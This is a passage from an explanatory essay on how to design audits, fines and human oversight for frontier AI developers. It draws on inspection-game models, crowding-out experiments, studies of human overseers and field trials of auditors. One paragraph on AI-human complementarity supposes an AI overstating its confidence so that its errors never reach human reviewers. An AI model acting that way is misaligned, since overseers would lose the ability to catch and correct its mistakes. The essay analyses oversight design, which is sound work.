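The original version of the law came closer, with caps of $10 million and $30 million. An amendment lowered them, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The attorney general might also treat one false report as several violations, since the law separately penalizes a developer that fails to follow its own safety framework. Two violations would bring the maximum to $4 million, still less than half the assumed gain.

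However, F includes everything the developer loses when the inspector catches it, not just the fine. If the state could also make the developer give up the $10 million, F would be $11 million, and a 91% chance of detection would deter it. That is still a demanding standard, so the state needs a substantial penalty in addition to the power to withdraw a model.

### When regulators are lax

The inspection game has two players. A research group around The Anh Han, a computer scientist at Teesside University, has added users and the media in a series of evolutionary models. In these models, members of each population copy whichever strategy is earning more, rather than calculating an equilibrium, and the researchers track which strategies spread.

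In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) model three populations. Users adopt AI systems or refuse them, developers build safe or unsafe ones, and regulators enforce the rules or cut corners. In the main simulations, a developer earns 4 when a user adopts its system, safety costs it 0.5, and the fine for unsafe development is 1.5. Because the fine exceeds the cost of safety, developers would earn more from building safe systems if regulators enforced the rules.

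In the basic version of the model, a regulator receives the same funding from AI adoption whether or not it enforces the rules, so it always earns more by cutting corners. Regulators become lax, and developers stop paying for safety. People still adopt unsafe AI if it is of some use to them, but refuse AI altogether if it does them net harm. Raising the fine has no effect because no regulator imposes it.

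Alalawi and colleagues then let governments pay regulators a bounty for each unsafe developer they catch. If the bounty is large enough, the populations can cycle. Regulators enforce, developers become safe, regulators stop enforcing because there is nobody left to catch, and unsafe development returns. With the figures in one set of simulations, the cycle centers on a point where a third of regulators enforce and a third of developers are unsafe. The share of regulators enforcing is again b/F, the developer's saving divided by the fine, or 0.5/1.5. In the simulations with finite populations, bounties fail to establish trust at all where unsafe AI does net harm.

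Private regulators who are paid by bounty lose that income when companies behave well. *Both eyes open* (2023) considers an alternative: the government pays each regulator in advance and takes the money back if it discovers wrongdoing at a company that regulator oversees. This rewards a regulator for having honest clients. But it also gives a regulator that has missed a violation a reason to keep it hidden, and the scheme needs a separate body to watch the companies, as *Both eyes open* acknowledges.

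In the most hopeful version, users can see each regulator's record and adopt AI only under a diligent one, so a lax regulator loses its funding. When enforcement costs 0.5 and adoption brings the regulator 4, safe development, enforcement and trust all spread, even without a large bounty. When enforcement costs 5, they do not spread, because the regulator would spend more than it could earn. The expensive case is realistic, since testing frontier models takes scarce experts and a lot of computing power.

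### Users and journalists as inspectors

In a newer model by the same group, users do the checking themselves. In *Trust or Check?*, Bashir, Song and colleagues (2026) define trust as checking less often and treat the fine as a fixed part of the rules instead of modelling regulators. They conclude that safe AI spreads widely when the fine exceeds the cost of safety and users can afford to check at least occasionally.

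Some of the simulations suggest that vigilant users can make up for a small fine. With a fine of 0.1 and a safety cost of 0.5, an unsafe developer earns 3.9 per round from users who never check, against 3.5 for a safe one. But a user who checks will leave after the first bad round, so the unsafe developer averages 0.39 over ten rounds. When the checking cost was low, all developers became safe. At a checking cost of 0.5, users grew complacent, developers took advantage, and safety rose and fell in cycles. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking and eventually stopped using AI.

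This supports Sztompka's claim that accountability makes trust a safer bet, but it counts against trusting completely, since users who stop checking because everyone is honest remove one reason to be honest.

Few users could check an AI model for weapons knowledge, so most would have to rely on someone else's report. In *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?*, Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) leave out the government and let users choose between free media that guess and paid media that investigate. Safe development can spread, but not if the investigations are unreliable or too expensive. If all users follow media that are right with probability q, a developer gains from safety when (2q − 1) times the value of adoption exceeds the cost of safety. With a value of 4 and a cost of 0.5, the media must be right more than 56% of the time. Reaching that accuracy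 is easier than getting users to pay for investigations, because they gain nothing from one once all developers are safe.

In *Media and responsible AI governance*, Balabanova, Bashir and colleagues (2025) model journalists and other commentators who investigate developers or regulators only when the gain to their reputation justifies the effort. They conclude that good governance depends on managing the incentives for high-quality commentary.

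### Language models as players

In *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025) had language models play the three-population game. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the user, the developer and the regulator in some runs, and Mistral Large played all three in others.

In single-round games, the two models reacted in opposite ways when users could condition their trust on the regulator's reputation. GPT-4o's agents became more trusting and more compliant, while Mistral's users refused AI, its developers acted unsafely and its regulators were lax, even when enforcement costs were low. Over ten rounds, GPT-4o's developers and regulators started out cooperative but became less so, while cooperation among Mistral's fell and then recovered.

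Since the payoffs were identical, the difference must come from the models. The experiment is therefore poor evidence about human regulators. Buscemi and colleagues also warn against automating AI governance, and the experiment is better evidence for that warning, because an agency that asked a language model how to design inspections could get opposite advice from two suppliers' models.

### What the models leave out

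The researchers chose the payoffs in these models rather than measuring them. The models can therefore expose a flaw in an arrangement, such as a regulator who earns the same for doing nothing, but they cannot be used to estimate how often real developers cheat or how large a fine New York needs. Alalawi and colleagues acknowledge that the companies in their model cannot move to a country with weaker rules, and that the model does not fully capture the race between developers. That race could matter a great deal if developers cut corners when they fall behind, as the title of *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) indicates. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), a review, calls existing models incomplete because they neglect the social context of AI development, and raises the question of how public scandals change developers'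 incentives.

A more serious gap for the capability test is that, in these models, the people who choose whether to adopt AI are also the people it harms. They can protect themselves by refusing to use it, but the victims of a biological weapon could not. In that case, discerning users would discipline the developer only if they cared enough about strangers' safety to switch.

In these games, the players' motives also stay the same however closely they are watched. A developer cannot take offence at an inspection or take pride in an honest report that nobody checks. If inspections crowd out honesty, as some critics of the knave assumption fear, a model with fixed payoffs will not capture that effect.

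## Laboratory experiments on control and on human overseers

The economist Bruno Frey has long argued that checks can crowd out honesty. In *A constitution for knaves crowds out civic virtues* (2002), a version of a 1997 article, he accepts that laws must be strict enough to deter people who would exploit them, but says that laws that express distrust risk destroying the goodwill of citizens and politicians who would have behaved well anyway.

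*Trusting Constitutions* (Frey, Stutzer and Benz, 2001) describes two ways control can weaken people's own motivation. People who act under orders no longer need their own reason to act, so that reason weakens. People who feel that nobody acknowledges their goodwill lose some self-esteem, which in turn reduces their goodwill. For example, an engineer who used to take pride in reporting failed runs may come to see the report as one more form to fill in.

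According to Frey and colleagues, a rule strengthens people's own motives if they helped make it, and weakens those motives more when controller and controlled are in closer contact. The point about contact is awkward for Braithwaite, whose regulator talks to the same few companies all the time. He could reply that close contact does harm only if it feels controlling, since Frey and colleagues also think that outside support strengthens motives. If helping to make a rule strengthens motives, that is a reason to let a developer's engineers help design the capability test. They might resent the test less, but their employer would gain influence over its own examination.

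Frey and colleagues tested their theory with data on Swiss tax evasion. Switzerland's 26 cantons differ in how much citizens decide directly, through meetings, referendums and initiatives. In data from 1965, 1970 and 1978, the share of income that taxpayers concealed was 7.7 percentage points below average in the most directly democratic cantons, after adjustment for tax rates, audits and other factors. It was 4 points above average in the least directly democratic cantons. The frequency of audits and the size of fines had no statistically significant effect.

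This evidence shows that taking part in decisions is associated with honesty, but not that checks destroy honesty. Honest citizens may also have been the ones who wanted direct democracy in the first place. Referendums are themselves an additional check, because they let voters overturn politicians' decisions. Frey's remedy therefore relies on distrust of officials, though it leaves the checking to citizens.

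Defenders of the knave assumption have reversed his argument, saying that politics makes people into knaves under any constitution. For example, a politician who knows that a popular belief is false can still win votes by acting on it, and removing the checks would leave that temptation in place. They add that constitutions with checks cultivate virtue better than those without. Habit could explain this, since an engineer who has had to record every failed run for years may find it unthinkable to hide one.

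The first part of this reply applies well to AI developers, who are under pressure to release early whether or not anyone inspects them. The second part is harder to judge, because people who follow a rule for years may learn to obey it only while someone is watching. Frey surveyed laboratory and field research and found compelling evidence for both crowding out and crowding in, though critics have since challenged some of that research.

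### The hidden costs of control

The best-known experiment on the subject is in Falk and Kosfeld's *Distrust* (2004), published in the *American Economic Review* in 2006 as *The Hidden Costs of Control*. Students in Zurich played a game in pairs. One, the agent, started with 120 points and decided how many to give up. The other, the principal, received two points for every point the agent gave up. Before the agent chose, the principal could set a minimum, which in one version was 10 points. Agents stated in advance how many points they would give up with the minimum and without it.

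A purely selfish agent gives 10 points if the principal sets that minimum and nothing otherwise, so a principal who expects a selfish agent should always set it. Most principals did not. Agents gave an average of 23 points when they were free to choose and 17.5 under the minimum, so principals who trusted the agent earned more, about 46 points compared with about 35. The minimum raised transfers from selfish agents, but generous agents reduced theirs by more than this gain. The gap in earnings was wider with a minimum of 5 points and almost disappeared with a minimum of 20.

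Later repetitions produced results more favorable to control. In 2012 Anthony Ziegelmeyer, Katrin Schmelz and Matteo Ploner reported four of them, with 476 students in all. Some agents again gave less when the principal controlled them, but the loss was usually smaller than the gain from imposing a minimum. The resentment therefore seems to be real but to vary in size between groups of people, so the Zurich figures are not a reliable estimate of how much goodwill an audit would lose.

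The strength of the control may matter as much as its presence. Bohnet, Frey and the economist Steffen Huck modelled contracts that a court enforces with some probability and tested the model in a laboratory. People kept their contracts when enforcement was strong or weak, but not when it was in between. A plausible explanation is that where courts are weak, people deal only with partners they have reason to trust, so a reputation for honesty is valuable. Moderate enforcement makes people less choosy about their partners but leaves cheating profitable.

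Falk and Kosfeld's high minimum fits this pattern, since it left resentful agents little room to give less. Both results are evidence against weak checks on AI. An auditor that catches one false report in five may offend honest developers about as much as one that catches four in five, but it deters much less false reporting.

Being checked may also make people resentful or cynical in ways that affect their behavior when nobody is checking. Galeotti, Maggian and Villeval (2020), in *Fraud Deterrence Institutions Reduce Intrinsic Honesty*, compared public transport passengers who had just had their tickets inspected with others who had not, and gave both groups a chance to keep money that wasn't theirs. The inspected passengers were more dishonest, including those who had paid their fares. Galeotti and colleagues think the most likely reason is that people learn from an inspection how common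 cheating is. Developers could learn the same thing from a regulator that publicizes every violation it finds.

### When a fine becomes a price

The economist Samuel Bowles has collected cases in which incentives backfired. In *Machiavelli's Mistake*, he describes six day care centres in Haifa that began to fine parents who collected their children late. Parents responded by being late twice as often, and the lateness continued when the centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks. Bowles thinks the fine put a price on lateness, so parents stopped seeing it as an imposition on the teachers and started seeing it as something they could buy.

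Boston's fire commissioner ended unlimited paid sick leave in December 2001 and docked the pay of firemen who took more than 15 days. The number who called in sick on Christmas and New Year's Day rose tenfold. The commissioner cancelled their holiday bonuses, and the following year they claimed 13,431 sick days, up from 6,432. Many apparently felt insulted, and some stopped working through minor injuries.

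Bowles suspects that large enough penalties would have worked in Boston and with the parents. The penalties failed because they changed what people thought of the act but were too small to deter it. The American state laws on frontier AI have the same defect. A developer that gains $10 million from a false report and risks a fine of $1 million can treat the fine as a fee, and executives who would have been ashamed to lie may now see lying as something the law lets them pay for.

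A larger fine would help. So would a penalty that people would see as blame rather than a fee, such as barring the executive who signed the report from holding a similar post.

Bowles thinks policymakers can find incentives that reinforce people's moral motives. He attributes much of the damage incentives do to the message they carry, such as an employer's distrust or greed. A regulator might therefore present the second capability test as protection for honest developers against rivals that cheat. That description would be accurate, because a developer that reports a failed test loses sales to any competitor that conceals one.

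### How much honesty a check can afford to lose

In the running example, the second test stops being worthwhile if it lowers the developer's chance of honesty from 95% to 90%, since the expected loss is then 50 with or without it. How much crowding out it takes to cancel a check's benefit depends heavily on how well the check works. A test that stops 90% of violations would still break even if honesty fell to 60%. One that stops only 20% breaks even with honesty at 95%, so any drop in honesty would make it not worth running. A regulator worried about Frey's effect would therefore do better to improve its test than to drop it, unless the improvement makes the test much more intrusive.

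The calculation covers only the conduct tested. If offended staff also become less candid about problems no one has thought to test for, the damage is greater than calculated, and a better test would not reduce it.

### Companies and their safety staff

The students in Zurich played for small sums and had no competitors or shareholders. For companies as such, by contrast, checks may protect more honesty than they destroy. A company has no self-esteem to injure, and Hume's point about parties suggests that it has less honour to lose than its members do. Competition also erodes honesty, even without inspections. If managers report a failed test and give up months of sales, their board may replace them with people who wouldn't. If the regulator tests every developer, honest managers can tell the board that a false report would probably be discovered.

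The case is different for the people who run the tests. Many of them could earn as much in other jobs and chose safety work because they think it matters. Their work is also very hard for outsiders to measure. An auditor can confirm that a team ran the prescribed test and recorded the score, but can't easily tell how hard the team tried to draw out a dangerous ability from the model. For the same reason, Bowles doubts that fines could motivate a fireman's bravery. If an audit led the team to do only what the checklist required, the model might pass a test it would have failed with a more curious team.

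This is a reason to audit results and records strictly while leaving the search for unexpected dangers to the staff's judgment. It also matters how the check is imposed. In Falk and Kosfeld's game, the agents knew that their own principal had chosen to restrict them, whereas a law that covers every developer, like a bank's two-signature rule, singles nobody out. An inspector can still make such a law feel personal, and Australian nursing homes complied better when inspectors treated the homes' managers as trustworthy.

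### People who oversee algorithms

Even a check that offends nobody is worthless if the person carrying it out misses the errors. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that prescribed or recommended human oversight, 23 of them laws or bills. Canada, for example, required a human to make the final decision when federal agencies used high-risk systems, and Washington State allowed some uses of facial recognition only with "meaningful human review".

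Green found that the policies assumed people could oversee algorithms, while the vast majority of research suggested that people could not do so reliably. He also argued that having a human nominally in charge could make agencies feel justified in adopting faulty systems, and could let agencies and their suppliers shift the blame for mistakes to a caseworker. He therefore proposed requiring agencies to produce evidence that their form of oversight works, an idea Laux took up. Green would also have the public review that evidence and approve the system before the agency could use it.

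Green wrote before chatbots were in general use, mostly about software that scores defendants, families and benefit claimants. The evidence on courts has since become more mixed. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, participants in one laboratory study changed their predictions in only 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. In another, advice made people more accurate, but still much less accurate than the algorithm. Real judges who received a risk assessment followed its recommendation 70% of the time in one study. People often overrode AI recommendations in several recent studies, and in one, a subset of judges outperformed the algorithm. Some overseers can therefore be very good even if the average one is not. A court or regulator that measured individual performance could find them and give them the difficult cases.

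### The European Commission's experiment

In *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre report one of the largest experiments on oversight. They first had 528 members of the public add up numbers against the clock and play a game in which they could repay or keep money that another player had lent them. They then trained AI systems to predict from personal characteristics who would do well. The "generic" systems used characteristics including gender and nationality and strongly favoured men, while the "fair" systems ignored gender and nationality.

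Next, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each made 12 mock hiring or lending decisions, choosing between two applicants each time. About a third had no AI, a third had advice from a fair AI system and a third had advice from a generic one. Their pay depended on how one of the applicants they chose had performed. The researchers told those with the generic system that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

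The warning had no visible effect. Gaudeul and colleagues reported at a conference that overseers followed the advice in 55% of cases, whether or not it was biased. Random choices would have matched the advice half the time, so the overseers barely deferred to it, but it still changed who was successful. Professionals without AI somewhat favoured women. Those with a fair system showed no such preference, and those with a generic system discriminated against women. The generic systems also led to discrimination against Italians, and the fair ones did not remove bias by nationality.

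The pay scheme helps explain why nobody corrected the machine. Most participants would have earned significantly more by following either system every time than by using their own judgment, so an overseer who rejected discriminatory advice on principle could expect to earn less. In interviews, 13 participants described similar conflicts at work, in which they put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. In Laux's terms, these overseers had the wrong incentives as well as limited competence.

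The participants also wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) endorses both and calls for continuous monitoring of the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions. Monitoring seems the most useful of the three, because a single choice between two applicants can't prove discrimination, but anyone who can see a few thousand choices can calculate how often women succeed.

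A warning may work better when it concerns the decision at hand. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) asked non-experts to grant or deny parole, first with basic facts about the candidate, then with an AI recommendation, and then with a note on whether the bias was low or high. The note made decisions fairer, but the study simulated the level of bias. A real overseer would need someone to measure it, and the company that sells the system would have a reason to report it as low.

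### Noticing an error and acting on it

An overseer has to notice that something is wrong and be willing to overrule the machine, and may have one of these abilities without the other. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts rated teaching videos, saw an AI system's ratings, some of which contained planted errors, and could then revise their own. Experts agreed with the planted errors much less than with the correct ratings. The share of errors they caught rose with the size of the error, from 29% at 2 points off to 41% at 3 points and 55% at 4 points.

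But the experts hardly acted on what they saw. They revised their own ratings in 21% of the cases with a planted error and in 17% of the cases where the AI was right. The similarity of these rates is worrying because it suggests that noticing an error had little influence on the final rating. The low rates are not a failure in themselves, since an expert who was right to begin with had good reason to leave the rating alone.

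Suppose an examiner in the running example had similar rates, overturning 21% of false passes and 17% of honest ones. Stopping 21% of violations saves 10.5, barely more than the test's cost of 10. If each wrongful delay costs society 250, as in the earlier example, the false alarms cost about 40. The developer and the public would both be better off without this examiner.

AI advice can also change how much evidence people demand before they say yes. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) separates this threshold from the ability to tell good cases from bad ones. People who worked without recommendations kept a cautious threshold, while those who saw recommendations became more willing to say yes, though their overall performance stayed the same. Participants who knew more about the task were better at telling cases apart, but their knowledge had no effect on the threshold. Laux's minimum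 standard of competence would therefore not prevent such a shift. An examiner could avoid the shift by recording a verdict before seeing the developer's.

### Helping people to check language models

Checking a language model is harder than checking a risk score, because the model can produce arguments for its answer. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people difficult questions with two possible answers and let them discuss each one with GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model. The model answered 75% of the questions correctly, and participants knew that it was usually but not always right. Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers.

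Reading both sides brought no overall advantage, but it made people more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong. For a safety check this may be the more important result, since an overseer adds nothing when the model is right. Because overall accuracy didn't improve, either the gain was too small to show in the total or people did worse on the questions the model got right. That trade-off is worthwhile only where a missed error is much worse than a false alarm.

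In a second experiment, participants researched the model's answers online, some with guidance from the model on how to check them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even the wrong ones. Being able to investigate therefore doesn't guarantee scepticism, and people may search mainly for confirmation. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier study with more encouraging results and found that its participants had probably succeeded partly because they had knowledge the model lacked. That advantage shrinks as models improve, and they have improved a great deal since GPT-4.

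Researchers at Google DeepMind got better results by dividing the work. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, took 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini models and asked people and an AI system to judge whether each was accurate. The AI could search the web and stated how confident it was in each verdict. The table shows how often each arrangement was right.

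| Who judged the sentences | Correct |
|---|---|
| One person | 75.1% |
| A majority vote of several people | 80.6% |
| The AI | 87.7% |
| The AI, with people judging the cases where it was unsure | 89.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the evidence that the AI had found | 91.3% |

Voting groups did better than a single overseer, as Laux's principle of collective decision would suggest, but still worse than the AI. People were useful because they made different mistakes from the AI. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, it was right only 60.5% of the time, against 71.3% for people. Sending such cases to people works only if the AI is unsure when it is likely to be wrong. A model that was confidently wrong, or that had an incentive to overstate its confidence, would never send those cases to a human.

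People relied too much on the AI when it showed them its verdict, reasoning and confidence. When it showed only search results and quotations, they did better where the AI was right and no worse where it was wrong. An outside examiner of a frontier model might likewise do better with the developer's raw logs than with the developer's conclusions.

More checking also helps, at least when the reviewer is an AI. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested one of Anthropic's Claude models on financial drafts, some of which contained one wrong figure. The reviewer could look up lines in the companies' accounts. It caught 32% of the errors with one lookup, 48% with three, and all of them with nine. The first lookup helped much more than any later one, so a quick check is worthwhile, but a regulator that needs to catch nearly every error has to do the full search. Human examiners get tired and might not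 catch every error however long they search.

Claims that oversight works also depend on what researchers count as success. *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026) argues that human oversight makes AI-assisted social science reliable, based on 280 research runs that three experts judged without knowing how each had been produced. The researchers counted a run as a success if the human in charge refused to approve it because of a flaw in its design. This is reasonable for a study of whether bad research gets through, but a supervisor who rejected everything would score perfectly on this measure. A regulator that used it should therefore also count the good work its examiners block.

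Good results may not last, either. As Jain and colleagues' raters became more skilled, the evidence that had helped them stopped helping, and the AI's verdicts and explanations began to make them less accurate. A developer that tested its oversight only once, on new examiners, could a year later be relying on a method that no longer worked. If the law requires evidence that oversight is effective, it should require new evidence once the examiners have some experience.

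## Field studies of auditors and inspectors

Unlike the overseers in these experiments, environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat had clients who could dismiss them for an unwelcome report. Economists ran a randomized trial there to test whether the auditors would report more honestly once their clients lost that power.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court ordered factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. The factory chose and paid the auditor, who visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and water, and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) lists several safeguards. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row, audit teams had to renew their certificates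 every two years, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose its certificate.

The safeguards did little. Auditors and factories said a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees (about $200 to $300). Factories reported paying 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile factory would have cost about 40,000. At those prices, many auditors could not have taken all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Factory owners then asked the court to abolish the scheme because the regulator did not follow up on the reports, but they lost.

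The trial covered 473 factories, most of them in textiles, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For two years, a randomly chosen half of them had audits under new rules:

1. The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
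4. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the colleges' closely earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

At the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at factories that still had ordinary audits. The table compares the two groups across all pollutants.

| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings that auditors reported as within the legal limit | 85% | 67% |
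| Readings within the limit when the colleges repeated them | 56% | 62% |
| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

The reform therefore removed about 80% of the false passes. These figures imply that ordinary auditors disclosed about 35% of violations and reformed auditors about 86%. In the running example, a smaller improvement, from 20% to 60%, changed a second test from barely worthwhile to clearly worthwhile. However, disclosing a violation stops it only if the regulator acts.

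Auditors usually lied by a small margin. Ordinary auditors reported 73% of airborne dust readings as between 75% and 100% of the limit, presumably because a narrow pass attracts little attention. The colleges found only 19% of readings in that range and 59% above the limit. Reformed auditors still reported 39% of dust readings in that range, against 14% on the repeat visits, so some of them must have kept inventing results. An AI regulator could look for the same pattern, since a cluster of models scoring just below a danger threshold would be suspicious.

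About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories with reformed audits. A few very dirty factories account for much of this estimate, which drops to between 0.11 and 0.14 if the most extreme readings are capped. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the factory's utilities in under 10% of cases when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but in over 70% when it was more than ten times the limit. Factories therefore cleaned up where an honest report would have been most likely to bring severe punishment. An AI law that secured honest audits but left officials unable to withdraw a dangerous model might change developers' conduct much less.

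### Which part of the reform worked

The trial doesn't show which change mattered most, because every factory in the treatment group got all of them. There is some evidence, though, that paying auditors a bonus for accuracy made them more honest. Reported pollution had been falling under the reformed audits as factories cleaned up, but it jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when the bonus began, with no similar jump under ordinary audits. But the researchers didn't randomize the timing of the bonus.

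The repeat visits probably helped too. Auditors who had recently had a reading repeated became more accurate at factories with ordinary audits, perhaps because they realized that the colleges might repeat readings there as well. The public transport passengers reacted in the opposite way, becoming less honest after a ticket inspection. But the trial is a poor test of crowding out, because the auditors showed so little honesty to begin with.

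Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and the same firm reported more pollution at factories where the new rules applied. The reform therefore did more than attract honest firms. Higher income alone is also unlikely to have made auditors more honest, since it would have affected their work at every factory.

Duflo and colleagues think each part of the reform depended on the others, which seems right. An auditor who is paid more but whose readings are never rechecked can keep the money and invent the readings. If factories still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency helps an auditor get work even when a few readings are rechecked. And an auditor assigned at random will still skip measurements if the fee doesn't cover them.

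A legislator who copied only one part of the reform would be going beyond the evidence. The Illinois law on AI audits resembles Gujarat's old scheme more than the reform, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor and no one has to repeat the auditor's work.

Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of about $7,300, but call the figures far from definitive. They also warn that the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors if the scheme had run longer than two years.

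### What an AI regulator could copy

An AI regulator could copy the first two changes fairly easily by charging developers a levy and assigning the auditors itself. It could also compare audit fees with the cost of the tests. If audits sold for less than the cost of the staff time and computing power required, the auditors would almost certainly be skipping some tests.

Repeating the measurements would be harder for AI. The colleges measured the same pollutants at the same places by the same standard methods, so a large disagreement was good evidence of a false report. AI testers have no equally settled way to measure whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Two honest teams might disagree because one worked harder to draw out the ability. If auditors earned a bonus for matching a second team's results, they could lose it by finding more than that team did. A regulator could avoid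 this by paying auditors for how many faults they find in models that engineers have secretly altered.

Gujarat also had plenty of auditors. In the first year 42 firms took part, and they offered to do more reformed audits than the trial needed, so the regulator could bar one without much trouble. If only three firms could test AI models for weapons knowledge, barring one would remove a third of the supply, and all three would know that the regulator was reluctant to do it.

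The colleges could also arrive at a factory and take their own sample from the boiler's exhaust. A frontier model runs on the developer's computers, so a surprise test needs the developer's cooperation or an existing legal right of access.

### Trust in Australian nursing homes

The Australian studies seem to favour a gentler approach. In 1987 the federal government took over nursing home inspections from the states and introduced 31 broad standards on matters such as health care, privacy and freedom of choice. *Procedural Justice and Regulatory Compliance* (Makkai and Braithwaite, 1996) describes how at least two inspectors, one of them a nurse, spent an average of six and a half hours in each home and rated it on every standard. They then discussed the ratings with the staff and agreed on what needed to change.

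Inspectors visited 410 homes and returned to 341 of them, mostly 18 to 20 months later. The ratings were unusually reliable. When independent inspectors rated 50 homes a second time, the correlations between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.93 to 0.96.

Braithwaite and Makkai linked trust to better compliance, but they measured trust by interviewing the directors of nursing who ran the homes. Their measure therefore shows how the inspectors came across to managers, which may differ from what the inspectors privately thought.

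Good care may have led inspectors to trust a home, rather than trust leading to good care. According to *Trust and Compliance*, inspectors were more distrustful of homes that were untrustworthy and at risk of slipping into poor care, and intervened more in them. Suppose an inspector notices that a home's best nurses are leaving and becomes suspicious. The director senses the suspicion, and the home does worse at the next inspection because it has lost its nurses. Adjusting for the home's first score would not remove this problem if the score did not yet reflect the departures. Since nobody assigned trusting and suspicious inspectors to homes at random, the study cannot show how much trust itself contributed to later scores.

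Related tests gave mixed results. In the 1996 study, Makkai and Braithwaite asked directors whether inspectors had been consistent, unbiased and respectful of their rights, and whether the directors had a say and could get mistakes corrected. The combined measure of fairness did not predict whether a home improved. Only having a say did, but the directors answered after the second inspection, when a good result might have made them remember the inspectors more kindly.

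Homes also improved more when their inspectors reported using praise often. A difference of one standard deviation in praise between inspection teams was associated with about one and a half more standards met. Because inspectors reported the praise themselves, the directors' memories could not distort this measure, but inspectors may have given the most praise to homes they saw trying hardest.

Fairness was much more closely related to directors' satisfaction with the inspection programme than to whether their homes improved. Satisfaction had a correlation of 0.54 with fairness, but only 0.15 with a home's second score. An AI regulator should therefore not treat developers' praise for its fairness as evidence that their models are safe.

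Braithwaite and Makkai (1991), in *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, found some support for the idea that nursing homes comply better when their directors expect inspectors to detect violations, but no support for an effect of likelier or harsher sanctions. This fits the inspection games in which better detection did more good than heavier fines, though the study could test only the narrow range of sanctions available to regulators.

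Fines can also hurt the wrong people. A company may have no self-esteem to injure, but its managers can resent a fine and shift the cost to others. The head of an American nursing home trade association told the researchers that an owner who resented a fine would take the money from food or medical supplies rather than profits.

The results from Gujarat and Australia conflict less than they seem to. Australian inspectors were government employees whom the homes did not choose or pay, so they lost no business by recording a failure. They could safely be friendly because the system had already made them independent. In Gujarat, factories were paying partly for their auditors' goodwill. The Australian evidence therefore supports having a public AI inspector treat developers with respect, but not letting developers hire their own auditors.

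### Familiar inspectors and capture

Rotating inspectors can reduce the risk of capture but breaks up useful relationships. Braithwaite, Makkai and Braithwaite (2007), in *Regulating Aged Care*, oppose constant rotation because respectful criticism worked best when the inspector already knew the director. They suggest keeping one familiar inspector on the team and replacing the other. This is a good compromise for AI, where Laux worried that rotation would waste scarce skill. Rotation also seems to be a weak safeguard by itself, since auditors in Gujarat misreported despite the three-year limit.

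Being close to an industry does not always make inspectors lenient. Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, found that three signs of capture among nursing home inspectors were distinct from one another: identifying with the industry, sympathizing with its difficulties and lacking toughness. An inspector who understands why an AI developer is struggling to run a test may still fail the developer.

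Braithwaite and colleagues conclude that capture explained little about inspections in Australia in the late 1980s, but that industry lobbying captured the policy process in the 1990s. The government cut resources for regulation, dismantled enforcement and abandoned unannounced inspections. Lobbying can therefore weaken an inspectorate even when its inspectors are honest. Advocates, unions, the media and sources inside the bureaucracy reacted so strongly that the government reversed most of these changes.

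Gunningham and Sinclair studied mine inspectors in New South Wales after a disaster led the inspectorate to replace advice and persuasion with a much harsher approach. They conclude that persuasion can lead to capture, but that turning to deterrence can be equally counterproductive because inspectors and mine operators deal with each other constantly and need some trust. The conclusion rests on fieldwork without a controlled comparison, but it fits Braithwaite's preference for a regulator that can move between persuasion and deterrence.

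### Ritualism

Braithwaite and colleagues later observed inspections in the United States, England and Australia and identified a different way for checks to fail. They found widespread "ritualism", the sociologist Robert Merton's term for following procedures while losing sight of the goal they are meant to achieve.

Their worst examples come from one American nursing home. After inspectors required it to put goals in residents' care plans, the staff wrote goals that were easy to meet, such as having a resident smoke in his room only three days a week. A doctor and a pharmacist had signed blank medication sheets in advance. For three weeks, many residents had received their sleeping pills at 8 a.m. instead of 8 p.m. The inspectors thought the home should probably close, but a nursing home lawyer had recently given them a hard time over another enforcement action, and they didn't want to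 go through that again.

Homes that knew an inspection was coming also brought in extra staff, flowers and pets to impress the inspectors. The researchers once arrived half an hour early for an inspection in Sydney and found staff spraying the entire home with fragrance to hide the smell of urine. An AI developer that knows the date of an audit could similarly move its best engineers to the safety team for the week.

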